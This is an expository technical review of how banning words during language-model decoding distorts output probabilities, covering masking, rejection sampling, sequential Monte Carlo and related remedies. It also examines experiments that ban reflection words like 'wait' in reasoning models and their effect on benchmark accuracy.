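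Conditioning can change more than a user wants. A player who bans "suddenly" probably wants the same story in other words, but conditioning would also steer the plot away from sudden events. Masking, however, has to force a substitute where the banned word would have appeared, which happens in 58 of every 100 stories, and the substitutes can be poor.

### Choices made before the ban takes effect

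Much of the research on this problem concerns computer code and data formats, where a grammar defines which outputs are valid and the software masks every token that would break it. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90 percent of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent. The grammar allowed both digits at the first step, and the model chose 0 about half the time. The grammar then forced it to write 00000, which the unsteered model would almost never have produced.

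*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) analyzes the same grammar for a model that assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The distortion can be far larger when the only allowed continuation is very unlikely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes A or B with equal probability and then a second letter. If AA is banned, masking turns every text that starts with A into AB. AB then has a probability of 0.5, even if the model would have written B after A only once in 10,000 times. Conditioning would give AB a probability of about 0.0001.

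In ordinary prose, step-by-step bans often leave a sentence with no good ending. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but "mortg" was probable only as the start of "mortgage", which is too long, and no reasonable word is left. In Melcer and colleagues' tests with banned vowels, a model had to explain how to tie a tie without the letter I, and masking led it to give measurements in "unches" and call the tie a "necktube".

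### Synonyms and antonyms gain alike

Masking has another effect, which occurs within a single step. Removing a token multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, whatever they mean. Take a restaurant review that has reached "The food was", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | No ban | "Delicious" banned | Its share given to "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
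| tasty | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| bland | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ban doubles the probability of "bland" as well as "tasty". The probability that the review praises the food falls from 0.65 to 0.30, while the probability that it criticises the food rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The user only wanted to avoid an overused adjective, but a negative review is now more likely than a positive one.

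In choice theory, this property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. In a standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take an otherwise identical blue bus. If the red buses stop running, the property implies that drivers still outnumber blue-bus passengers two to one, so a third of the red-bus passengers take the blue bus and the rest start driving. Real passengers would mostly take the blue bus. "Delicious" and "tasty" are like the two buses, but masking does not account for their similarity.

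Conditioning on whole texts does not solve this, because it also scales up all acceptable texts by the same factor. If "tasty" and "bland" are equally likely to be followed by an acceptable ending, their probabilities rise by the same factor. The remedies below therefore correct the choice between openings A and B but do not preserve the banned word's meaning. Raising the probability of its synonyms can help preserve it. Adding a bias of about +1.5 on "tasty" to the ban reproduces the last column of the table. A prefix that has already called the meal wonderful also helps, because "bland" then starts with a low probability and doubling it does little harm.

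### Drawing whole texts again

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition the output on the absence of a banned word. The software generates a full text without restrictions, checks it and starts again if it contains the word. The accepted texts have exactly the right conditional probabilities, and the method needs no access to the model's logits. In the example of the two openings, 42 percent of texts pass, so each accepted text takes an average of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts.

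The number of attempts needed to draw a text that follows the rule rises quickly with length. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule, a text of 200 tokens needs about 7.5 attempts on average, and a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 23,000. Redrawing is practical for short answers with rare violations, but unworkable for a rule that the model breaks constantly.

### Estimating the chance of a clean finish

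Redrawing discards the information each failure gives about which prefixes are risky. Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), records this information and uses it to estimate Z, here the chance of finishing without breaking the rule. ASAp starts by setting this chance to 1 for every prefix that could still lead to a valid text, as masking implicitly does. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and subtracts from its estimates the probability of the tokens that would have broken the rule.

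Suppose that, in the example with two openings, the banned word can only come right after the opening. The first sample begins with A, where the banned word turns out to have a probability of 0.9, so the estimated chance of finishing without the banned word after A falls from 1 to 0.1. The weights of the openings are now 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.13. After a sample begins with B, the estimate for B falls from 1 to 0.9, and the probability of A rises to the correct 0.14.

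Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true chances with enough samples, but the first sample is no better than one from masking. A story also has far more than two possible openings, and sampling one does little to improve the estimates for the others.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that the exact calculation is intractable in general. The proof constructs a model whose first m tokens randomly assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. The model then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula and writes one more token if it does not. The probability of stopping after m tokens is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. A fast way to compute this probability for any formula would also be a fast way to count its satisfying assignments, and no such method is known. Even a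 rule as simple as "end at exactly this length" can therefore make exact conditioning intractable. Requiring a fixed beginning is easy, because the software can supply it and let the model continue.

This result concerns exact answers in the worst case. For an ordinary model and a common banned word, 100 trial continuations of opening A would estimate its chance of finishing without the word at roughly 0.1, give or take 0.03. Exact answers are also possible for models with a simpler structure. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves this for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. At a given stage, such a model predicts each position independently, so an algorithm can sum over all the ways of satisfying a rule if a finite-state machine can check that rule.

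### Backing up part of the way

ASAp returns to the start of the text after every violation. Melcer and colleagues designed approximately aligned decoding to keep as much of the text as possible. It updates the probabilities in the same way, then checks the tokens already written in order. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, or always if the new one is higher. It draws a replacement for the first token it rejects, and the model continues from there.

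In the example, when the software reaches the banned word after A, it lowers A's probability from 0.6 to 0.13. It therefore keeps A with a probability of 0.13/0.6, or 0.22, and otherwise switches to B. Over many stories, A's probability is about 0.18, close to the ideal 0.14. The Antislop sampler returns only to the first token of the banned phrase, so A's probability would stay at 0.6.

The main test gave a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, 25 prompts, each for a short text without a particular vowel. Four AI researchers rated the outputs without being told which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5. They also scored, from 1 to 3, whether the text avoided the letter through proper word choice or through tricks such as leaving letters out. Compute is the number of times the model ran for each token in the final text.

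| Method | Quality | Proper choice of words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Backtracking recovered most of the quality that masking had lost, but took about four times as much computation. ASAp scored low because it was limited to 2,000 model runs per text. It often reached that limit after a word or two, and its output for one set of instructions for tying a tie was just "To create". The test is small, with one rating per text. Banning a vowel also affects a large part of the vocabulary, so a ban on a few words would trigger much less backtracking.

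### Sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler can also write several texts at once and compare them as it goes. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes this method and reports that it takes about as much computation as beam search, an older method that also extends several partial texts in parallel.

The correction relies on a quantity that masking computes anyway. Let s_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, before the software rescales them. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by s_t, so the probability of a whole text x becomes

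P_mask(x) = P(x) / (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n)

Multiplying each text's weight by the product of its s_t values corrects this distortion. A text gets a low weight if the ban removed much of the probability as it was generated, and keeps a weight of about 1 if the ban removed almost none.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until every text is complete:

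1. Extend each partial text by one token, using masking.
2. Multiply its weight by s_t, and by the result of any further check on the text so far.
3. Draw a new set of partial texts from the current one in proportion to the weights, and reset the weights to be equal.

Suppose six of ten partial texts begin with A and four with B. The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Weighting each text by that probability gives the A texts a combined weight of 0.6 and the B texts 3.6, so A gets its correct share, 0.6/4.2, or 0.14. Redrawing would leave one or two A texts and eight or nine B texts. In practice, the software redraws only when a few texts have most of the weight, because each redraw replaces some texts with copies of others.

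The result is approximate. If all ten texts open badly, no weighting can produce a good one. The number of partial texts needed grows exponentially with how far the masked distribution is from the intended one, as measured by KL divergence.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten partial texts on tasks that included writing database queries, stating planning goals and designing molecules. Correcting the weights of finished texts, without redrawing, raised accuracy on database queries from 0.559 under masking to 0.597 and the average drug-likeness of the molecules from 0.189 to 0.228, but made no difference to the planning goals. The full method scored 0.620 on database queries, 0.577 on planning goals and 0.419 on molecules, but much of that gain came from task-specific checks, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal. Loula and colleagues describe the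 gains from correcting masking as modest and suggest that the distortion may be worse in natural language than in these formal tasks.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo, which works on finished texts instead. The method keeps the beginning of a text, rewrites the rest, and then accepts or rejects the change. Princis et al. (2025) note in *TreeCoder* that the method can converge quickly on structured tasks and that users can choose how long to run it. Sequential Monte Carlo makes better use of graphics processors but needs more memory.

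### Adaptive rejection sampling

Masking is trivial for a ban on a list of tokens, because the list specifies in advance which tokens to remove. Other rules require a program to examine the text, for instance to check that brackets match or that a database query is valid. Running such a program on every possible next token can take more than 100,000 checks per step.

Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these checks. Their software draws a token from the model's distribution and checks only that one. If the token breaks the rule, the software removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking, since both methods remove only forbidden tokens. Two or three checks are usually enough, because the model's most probable tokens tend to be valid. On a pattern-matching task, the method took 0.13 seconds per example,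 compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

This shortcut no longer yields s_t, which sequential Monte Carlo needs for its weights. To estimate it, the software continues drawing until it finds a second valid token, which may be the same as the first. It then computes

estimate of s = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. For opening A, where a single banned token has a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 0.05 in 90 percent of cases, 0.5 in 9 percent and 1 in 1 percent. Their average is exactly 0.1, the true value. Individual estimates are rough, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires them to be right on average.

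The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for Llama models with 8 billion parameters, with seconds per example in brackets. The first column of results uses adaptive rejection sampling instead of full masking, and the last column adds the weights and redraws.

| Task | Single text | Ten whole texts, invalid ones discarded | Five weighted partial texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 (1.07) | 0.600 (2.76) | 0.608 (5.33) |
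| JSON documents | 0.781 (3.78) | 0.845 (6.24) | 0.903 (10.51) |
| Planning goals | 0.180 (0.77) | 0.205 (4.55) | 0.528 (2.62) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58) | 0.539 (1.96) | 0.568 (1.52) |
| Text patterns | 0.993 (0.13) | 0.781 (0.28) | 0.990 (0.36) |

Weighting helped most with planning goals, where ten attempts at a whole text rarely included a correct one. For database queries, discarding invalid texts did almost as well as weighting in half the time. Lipkin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on text patterns and JSON, a common data format, to more exact checks, which allow a partial text only if it can still be finished properly. But the scores for both tasks measure only whether an answer is valid, so they could not have revealed a distortion among the valid answers. These results are better evidence that weighting avoids partial texts that cannot be finished properly than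 that it restores the model's original relative probabilities for valid texts.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, combined sequential Monte Carlo with an estimate of how likely a partial text is to end up valid. As in TRACE, the estimate comes from a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. They used the estimate to choose the next token, so that the sampler avoids bad openings instead of reducing their weight afterwards. They also limited the text's length and masked every token from which no valid text could finish within that limit. Ordinary masking has no such limit, so a model can keep opening brackets without ever closing them.

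With four partial texts, ordinary masking produced valid JSON in 95.3 percent of cases, and both of their methods in all. Accuracy improved less. On 500 database questions, it was:

| Method for choosing tokens | 1 text | 4 texts | 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking with a length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

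Even with ordinary masking, using eight texts instead of one gained more than seven points. Looking ahead added about two points, or roughly ten questions, which could be chance. With a single text, the hidden Markov model did worse than masking. On a separate task, calling software functions, it made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times as slow as with no constraint, depending on its size. Masking, with or without the length limit, added at most 10 percent to generation time. Dang and colleagues needed two to five hours on a graphics processor to prepare the hidden Markov model, though only once for each language model.

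### When masking is good enough

The formula for P_mask implies a limit on the distortion. Let v be the chance that an unsteered text breaks the rule. Masking divides an acceptable text's unsteered probability by numbers no greater than 1, so the probability never falls. Conditioning multiplies the same unsteered probability by 1/(1 − v). The probability of any outcome, such as a happy ending, can therefore differ by at most v between the two methods. If 2 percent of unsteered texts contain the banned word, the difference is at most two percentage points. In the example of the two openings, v is 0.58 and the two methods' probabilities for opening A differ by 0.46.

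Even when v is large, masking gives the right probabilities if the product of the s_t values is the same for every acceptable text. If a banned word is equally likely after every opening, masking it does not favour one opening over another, though its replacement may still read badly.

Melcer and colleagues' programming test shows how a small v limits the damage. They stopped a 15-billion-parameter model from using nonexistent function names on a benchmark of Python tasks. Masking solved 30.8 percent of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 31.6 percent for both approximately aligned decoding and ASAp. The gap was small because the ban affected only a fifth of the tasks. On those tasks, masking solved 22.1 percent, approximately aligned decoding 25.9 percent and ASAp 26.1 percent.

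A user can estimate v, the fraction of texts that contain the word without the ban, from a sample of a hundred such texts. If only a few contain it, masking is fine. If half do, redrawing whole texts takes two attempts on average and is exact. The more complicated methods are worthwhile when nearly every text breaks the rule, but they need the model's probabilities at each step. With a hosted model that does not return them, such as GPT-6 Astra, redrawing whole texts is the only one of these remedies that works.

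## When the concept returns in other words: experiments on reasoning models

Even when a ban removes every word on its list, the model may express the concept in other words. Researchers have studied this substitution most closely in reasoning models, which often write "wait", "hmm" or "maybe" and then recheck a step or try another approach. Many of the rechecks are redundant, so several groups have banned these words to save tokens. A ban should reduce the checking if the words cause it, but if they only accompany it, the model should keep checking in other words.

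### The NoWait experiment

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) called their ban NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*. To choose which words to ban, they had QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, attempt the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 32 times. They split the solutions at paragraph breaks and collected the most frequent words. Their text mentions 15 keywords, but the printed list has 17, including clear signs of second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternative", and everyday words, such as "but", "now", "another" and "any".

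They then searched each model's vocabulary for tokens that contained a keyword, removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh", and banned the rest. They must have allowed many other words too, because one solution written under the ban contains "know", "anyway" and "checking", which match "now", "any" and "check".

With the ban, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 66.67 to 68.00 percent, and its average solution shrank by 31 percent, from 15,240 tokens to 10,548. The reduction in length is the more important result, since the accuracy gain amounts to two answers out of 150 (five runs of 30 problems). The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the ban. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than AIME.

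| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
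| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

Accuracy fell in all eight of Wang and colleagues' tests with images, so these tests do not support their conclusion that the ban saves tokens without compromising the models' usefulness. The largest loss was on EMMA-mini, a set of problems that require reasoning over text and pictures together. The vision-language model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.75 to 27.50 percent, losing about a fifth of its correct answers, while its solutions became 60 percent shorter. Qwen3-32B also lost six points on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the graduate-level science questions.

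The last four models in the table learned to reason by distillation, which means training on solutions that a stronger model wrote. Their scores fell only slightly on AMC 2023 but by 9 to 17 points on AIME 2025. The first three models also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts are correct, and their scores fell much less. According to Wang and colleagues, distilled models depend on the structure of the solutions they copied, and the ban breaks that structure.

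The contrast on AIME 2025 is less clear within the Qwen3 family. The four Qwen3 models rank by size under the ban, as expected, but the largest has the lowest score without it. If Qwen3-32B had matched the 14B model's 78.0 percent without the ban, the ban would have lowered its score by 13.6 points, about as much as it did for the related distilled models. Qwen3-32B's small loss may therefore be due to an unusually low starting score. The contrast on AIME 2024 does not have this problem, but it is smaller.

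The solutions written under the ban also contain substitutes for the banned words. After solving one problem, Qwen3-32B wrote "Hold on, before finalizing answer, let me confirm". It checked both equations, continued with "BUT hold on", and then solved the problem again under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". The ban evidently missed the capitalised forms of "but" and "alternative". QvQ-72B-Preview switched languages in the middle of English sentences, using the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other".

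The ban cut the QvQ solution, which concerned a video of a pendulum, from 2,119 tokens to 445. Wang and colleagues call the short version more direct, but it describes the video at length and then gives the correct answer without any argument about the pendulum's energy, which the question was about. The ban seems to have removed most of the reasoning along with the doubts.

### Nine words and their replacements

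Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about such bans in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They collected passages in which reasoning models' outputs expressed doubt about a step although no error had surfaced, and used GPT-5 to extract the words that expressed the doubt. "Wait" appeared in 73 percent of these passages and "maybe" in 33 percent. The other seven words were "actually", "check", "hmm", "perhaps", "might", "seems" and "alternatively".

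A logit bias of −100 on these nine words lowered the performance of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by around 10 percent. The score was the average over eight attempts at each problem. In some of the solutions, the models had replaced the banned words:

| Usual wording | Wording under the ban |
|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check" | "But hold on, let me" |
| "Hmm" | "No, that's not quite right" |
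| "Maybe", "Perhaps" | "It's possible that", "Suppose" |
| "Alternatively" | "Another way to see this" |
| "Actually" | "I realize", "On closer look" |
| "Let me check" | "Let me verify" |

Kim and colleagues do not count how often the models expressed doubt in other words. If much of the doubt survived this way, the 10 percent loss understates how much the models depend on doubt. To remove the doubt itself, they told each model to solve problems without expressing any uncertainty, kept 800 correct solutions and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 50.0 to 30.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

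These losses probably overstate the effect. The 80.0 percent is the best of three sampling settings, and the same model scored 50.0 percent at a temperature of zero. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on 800 of its own ordinary solutions, which would show how much harm fine-tuning does by itself.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues added doubt instead of removing it. They took failed solutions from two models that rarely question themselves, cut them off at various points and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. This rescued around 15 percent of the failed solutions, although the phrase did not point to any error. Letting the model continue from the same point without the phrase rescued fewer, and almost none when 90 percent of the solution was already written.

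Most doubts are still unfounded. GPT-5 classified only about a quarter of the unprompted doubts in four reasoning models as coming after the solution had gone wrong, and the rest as doubts about correct steps. This helps explain why a ban can save many tokens with only a small loss in performance, and why that loss is rarely zero, since most of the checks it removes are unnecessary but some are needed.

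### Prompting, banning and control words

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared banning a list of words with instructing the model to avoid them. The list has 31 distinct words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" but also "I", "we", "let", "using" and "like". The ban blocked the token that would complete a listed word. The instruction was to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words. The experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and limited every answer to 4,096 tokens.

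The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt and the percentage they solved at least once in 16 attempts. BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

| Model and test | First attempt: unsteered | Instruction | Ban | 16 attempts: unsteered | Instruction | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
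| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 81.3 | 64.2 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
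| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

On the first attempt, the ban helped the larger model on every test except GSM8K, while the instruction hurt it on every test except AIME. The smaller model gained more from the instruction than from the ban on the two general tests, and lost accuracy on both mathematics tests with either method. With the instruction, every AIME score matches a whole number of problems out of 30, so the drop to 6.7 percent may reflect two correct answers in a single run.

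Yu and colleagues emphasise the results for 16 attempts as a sign that the model can still find correct solutions. On multiple-choice tests, however, varied guessing raises this score. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and 16 random guesses would include the right one about 81 percent of the time, which is more than either model achieved. The AIME result is more informative because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The ban raised the larger model's AIME score from 48.1 to 58.8 percent, or about three more problems out of 30.

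To find out whether the choice of words mattered, they repeated the tests with two control lists. One contained arbitrary words such as "near", "large" and "simple", and the other contained words about as frequent as the original ones. The original list gave higher first-attempt accuracy than either control in every comparison. For the ban on the larger model, the figures were:

| Words banned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
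|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| Original list | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| Arbitrary words | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
| Words of similar frequency | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

The frequency-matched control lists are not quite neutral, because they include "that", "number" and "total", which are harder to avoid in a calculation than "hmm". The instruction's largest gain was nearly as large with control words. Asking the smaller model to avoid the original words raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 28.0 to 33.1 percent, and asking it to avoid arbitrary words raised it to 32.4 percent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the request for formal language, which was the same in both prompts.

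GPT-5.4-mini then classified each response by whether the model checked or revised its reasoning. Under the ban, the larger model still did much of its checking. On GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained a check still did, though often in a different place. In one example, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer. The instruction, by contrast, removed the check from many GSM8K responses. On MMLU-Pro, it made "wait" more frequent, although "wait" was one of the words the model was supposed to avoid.

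### Penalties that spare some reflections

Other methods try to suppress only the unhelpful interruptions. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) focused on rechecks that only confirm what the model has already worked out. The model often gave "wait" a fairly low probability at the start of such a recheck and could just as easily have continued the solution. The probability tended to be higher before a more useful reflection. The paper's rule therefore bans "wait" only at steps where its probability is below a threshold.

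With a threshold of 0.7, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated 11 percent fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy stayed at 88.2 percent. QwQ-32B generated 9 percent fewer, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token counts slightly more but lowered each model's accuracy by a point. Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model on the same tests they report, so a new task might need a different one.

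The threshold does little to stop a loop that has already started. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found that inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens. In the 100 responses where it occurred most often, its average probability was 0.88, high enough that a threshold of 0.7 would not suppress it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, wanted instead to stop models from abandoning good ideas too early. More than 70 percent of the wrong solutions they examined contained at least one line of reasoning that, according to at least one of two other models, could have led to the right answer. Their thought-switching penalty lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" for a set number of tokens after each new line of reasoning begins. The best of 20 settings on AIME problems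 from 2022 and 2023 subtracted 3 from the logits for 600 tokens, which cuts the odds of a switch word to about a twentieth of their original value. It reached 39.8 percent accuracy, but the other settings ranged from 35.2 to 39.4 percent without a clear pattern.

In a later test, *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that the penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 28.9 to 31.3 percent, a gain of less than one problem in 30. A general instruction to explore each idea thoroughly had almost no effect. The paper attributes the penalty's small gain to the fact that it applies whether or not the current idea is still promising. The paper's own method, which encourages deeper exploration of promising ideas, reached 40.0 percent.

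The time limit also makes the penalty a poor way to shorten solutions. Liu and colleagues applied it to "wait" on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A window of 600 tokens left the average length unchanged, while extending the penalty to the whole solution cut the length by 22 percent and lowered accuracy from 64.9 to 63.9 percent. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) uses such words as a cue instead of penalizing them. When the model writes "wait" or "alternatively", the software tests whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer the question.

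### Why the results disagree

Model size does not explain why some bans hurt performance and others improve it. A ban lowered the performance of Kim and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model by about 10 percent, while NoWait barely affected QwQ-32B, which is the same size. Among the distilled Qwen3 models, scores on AIME 2025 fell by 13 points for the smallest and 17 for the largest.

The length of the word list cannot explain the difference either. Kim's list was the shortest of the three, at nine words, and caused a clear loss, while Yu's was the longest, at 31, and often came with a gain. A longer list probably does more harm, other things being equal. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by extending their rule, with a threshold of 0.9, to cover "alternatively" and "but" as well as "wait". Token savings grew from 19 to 44 percent, but accuracy fell from 64.2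 to 62.4 percent.

Distillation accounts for much of the difference between NoWait's main results and Kim's, since Kim tested only distilled models. However, distillation and reinforcement learning overlap. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists QwQ-32B among the models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, whereas Wang, Feng and colleagues treat it as a product of reinforcement learning. Distillation also doesn't explain Yu's gains, because Yu's larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the same one that lost eight points on AIME 2024 under NoWait.

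The most important difference between those two tests is probably the token limit. NoWait allowed 32,768 tokens per solution, and its ban lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 34.7 to 26.7 percent. Yu allowed only 4,096, and the ban raised accuracy from 21.6 to 23.4 percent. A tight limit favors any method that shortens solutions, because a solution cut off by the limit usually counts as wrong. Suppose 40 percent of solutions finish in time and 60 percent of those are correct, for an accuracy of 24 percent. If a ban lets 55 percent finish but only half of those are correct, accuracy rises to 27.5 percent even though the reasoning is worse.

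The token limit in Yu's tests was tight. Without steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.1 percent on AIME 2024 with 4,096 tokens. Ding and colleagues measured 21.8 percent for the same model with 8,192 tokens. Liu and colleagues measured 31.7 percent with about 32,000 tokens, and the model's solutions in that test averaged 16,416 tokens. The model scored 7.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to finish even a multiple-choice question.

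Ding and colleagues provide more direct evidence of this effect. They banned eight expressions, including "hold on", on the smaller model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They report a 30.6 percent saving in tokens and a change in average score from 43.9 to 44.0, although the six test scores in their table average 41.5 without the ban and 40.9 with it. The share of failures that they traced to excessive reflection or a cut-off answer fell from 86 to 37 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so other errors must have replaced most of those failures. The model finished more often with the ban, but many of the additional answers were wrong.

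The token limit may not fully explain the different results. Yu's smaller model lost five points on AIME 2024 under the ban despite the tight limit, though chance could account for much of that loss because the test has only 30 problems. The two experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model also used different word lists. A proper test would apply one list to one model at several limits, which none of these papers did.

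Task difficulty also matters. Under NoWait, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost one point on AMC 2023 but eight or nine on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Both vision-language models lost the most on EMMA-mini, the one of the four image tests where their scores were lowest to begin with. Kim and colleagues found that models use words of doubt more often on harder problems, so a ban interferes with more steps on those problems. But Ding and colleagues tested competition problems at five difficulty levels and saw little change in accuracy at any of them. Their limit may have hidden a loss by letting more long solutions finish.

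The results suggest that a ban does the least harm when the problems are easy, when the model was trained with reinforcement learning, or when long solutions would run out of tokens. It does the most harm when a distilled model has a hard problem and enough tokens to solve it.

### Counting "wait" as a sign of reflection

Researchers often use these words to measure how much a model reflects. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for example, counts a response as reflective if it contains an expression such as "wait", "hold on", "let me check", "rethink" or "verify". These expressions became rarer after fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that the original model relied more on revising its own work. The count alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model checks its work less or has learned to use other words when it checks.

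The words a model uses when it reconsiders depend heavily on its training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that had almost never used "wait" before reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of them still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models that learned from written-out reasoning instead, 13 picked up the word. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tends to begin its sentences with "but" and "perhaps", so someone who counted only "wait" would conclude that it hardly ever reconsiders anything.

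A high count does not show that the reflection is useful either. Ding and colleagues found twice as many of these words in wrong answers as in correct ones, probably in part because hard problems produce both doubt and errors. A total count also combines different uses of the same word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates cases of "wait" that come before the correct answer becomes likely, when the model is still changing course, from those that come afterwards, when it is rechecking a result.

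Using another model to judge whether a text contains reflection removes the need for a word list, but the judge can make errors too. Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge could reverse a trend that human readers had identified. In Yu's experiment, the judge was also instructed to classify incomplete responses as containing no reflection, so a response cut off by the 4,096-token limit could be counted that way even if it contained some.

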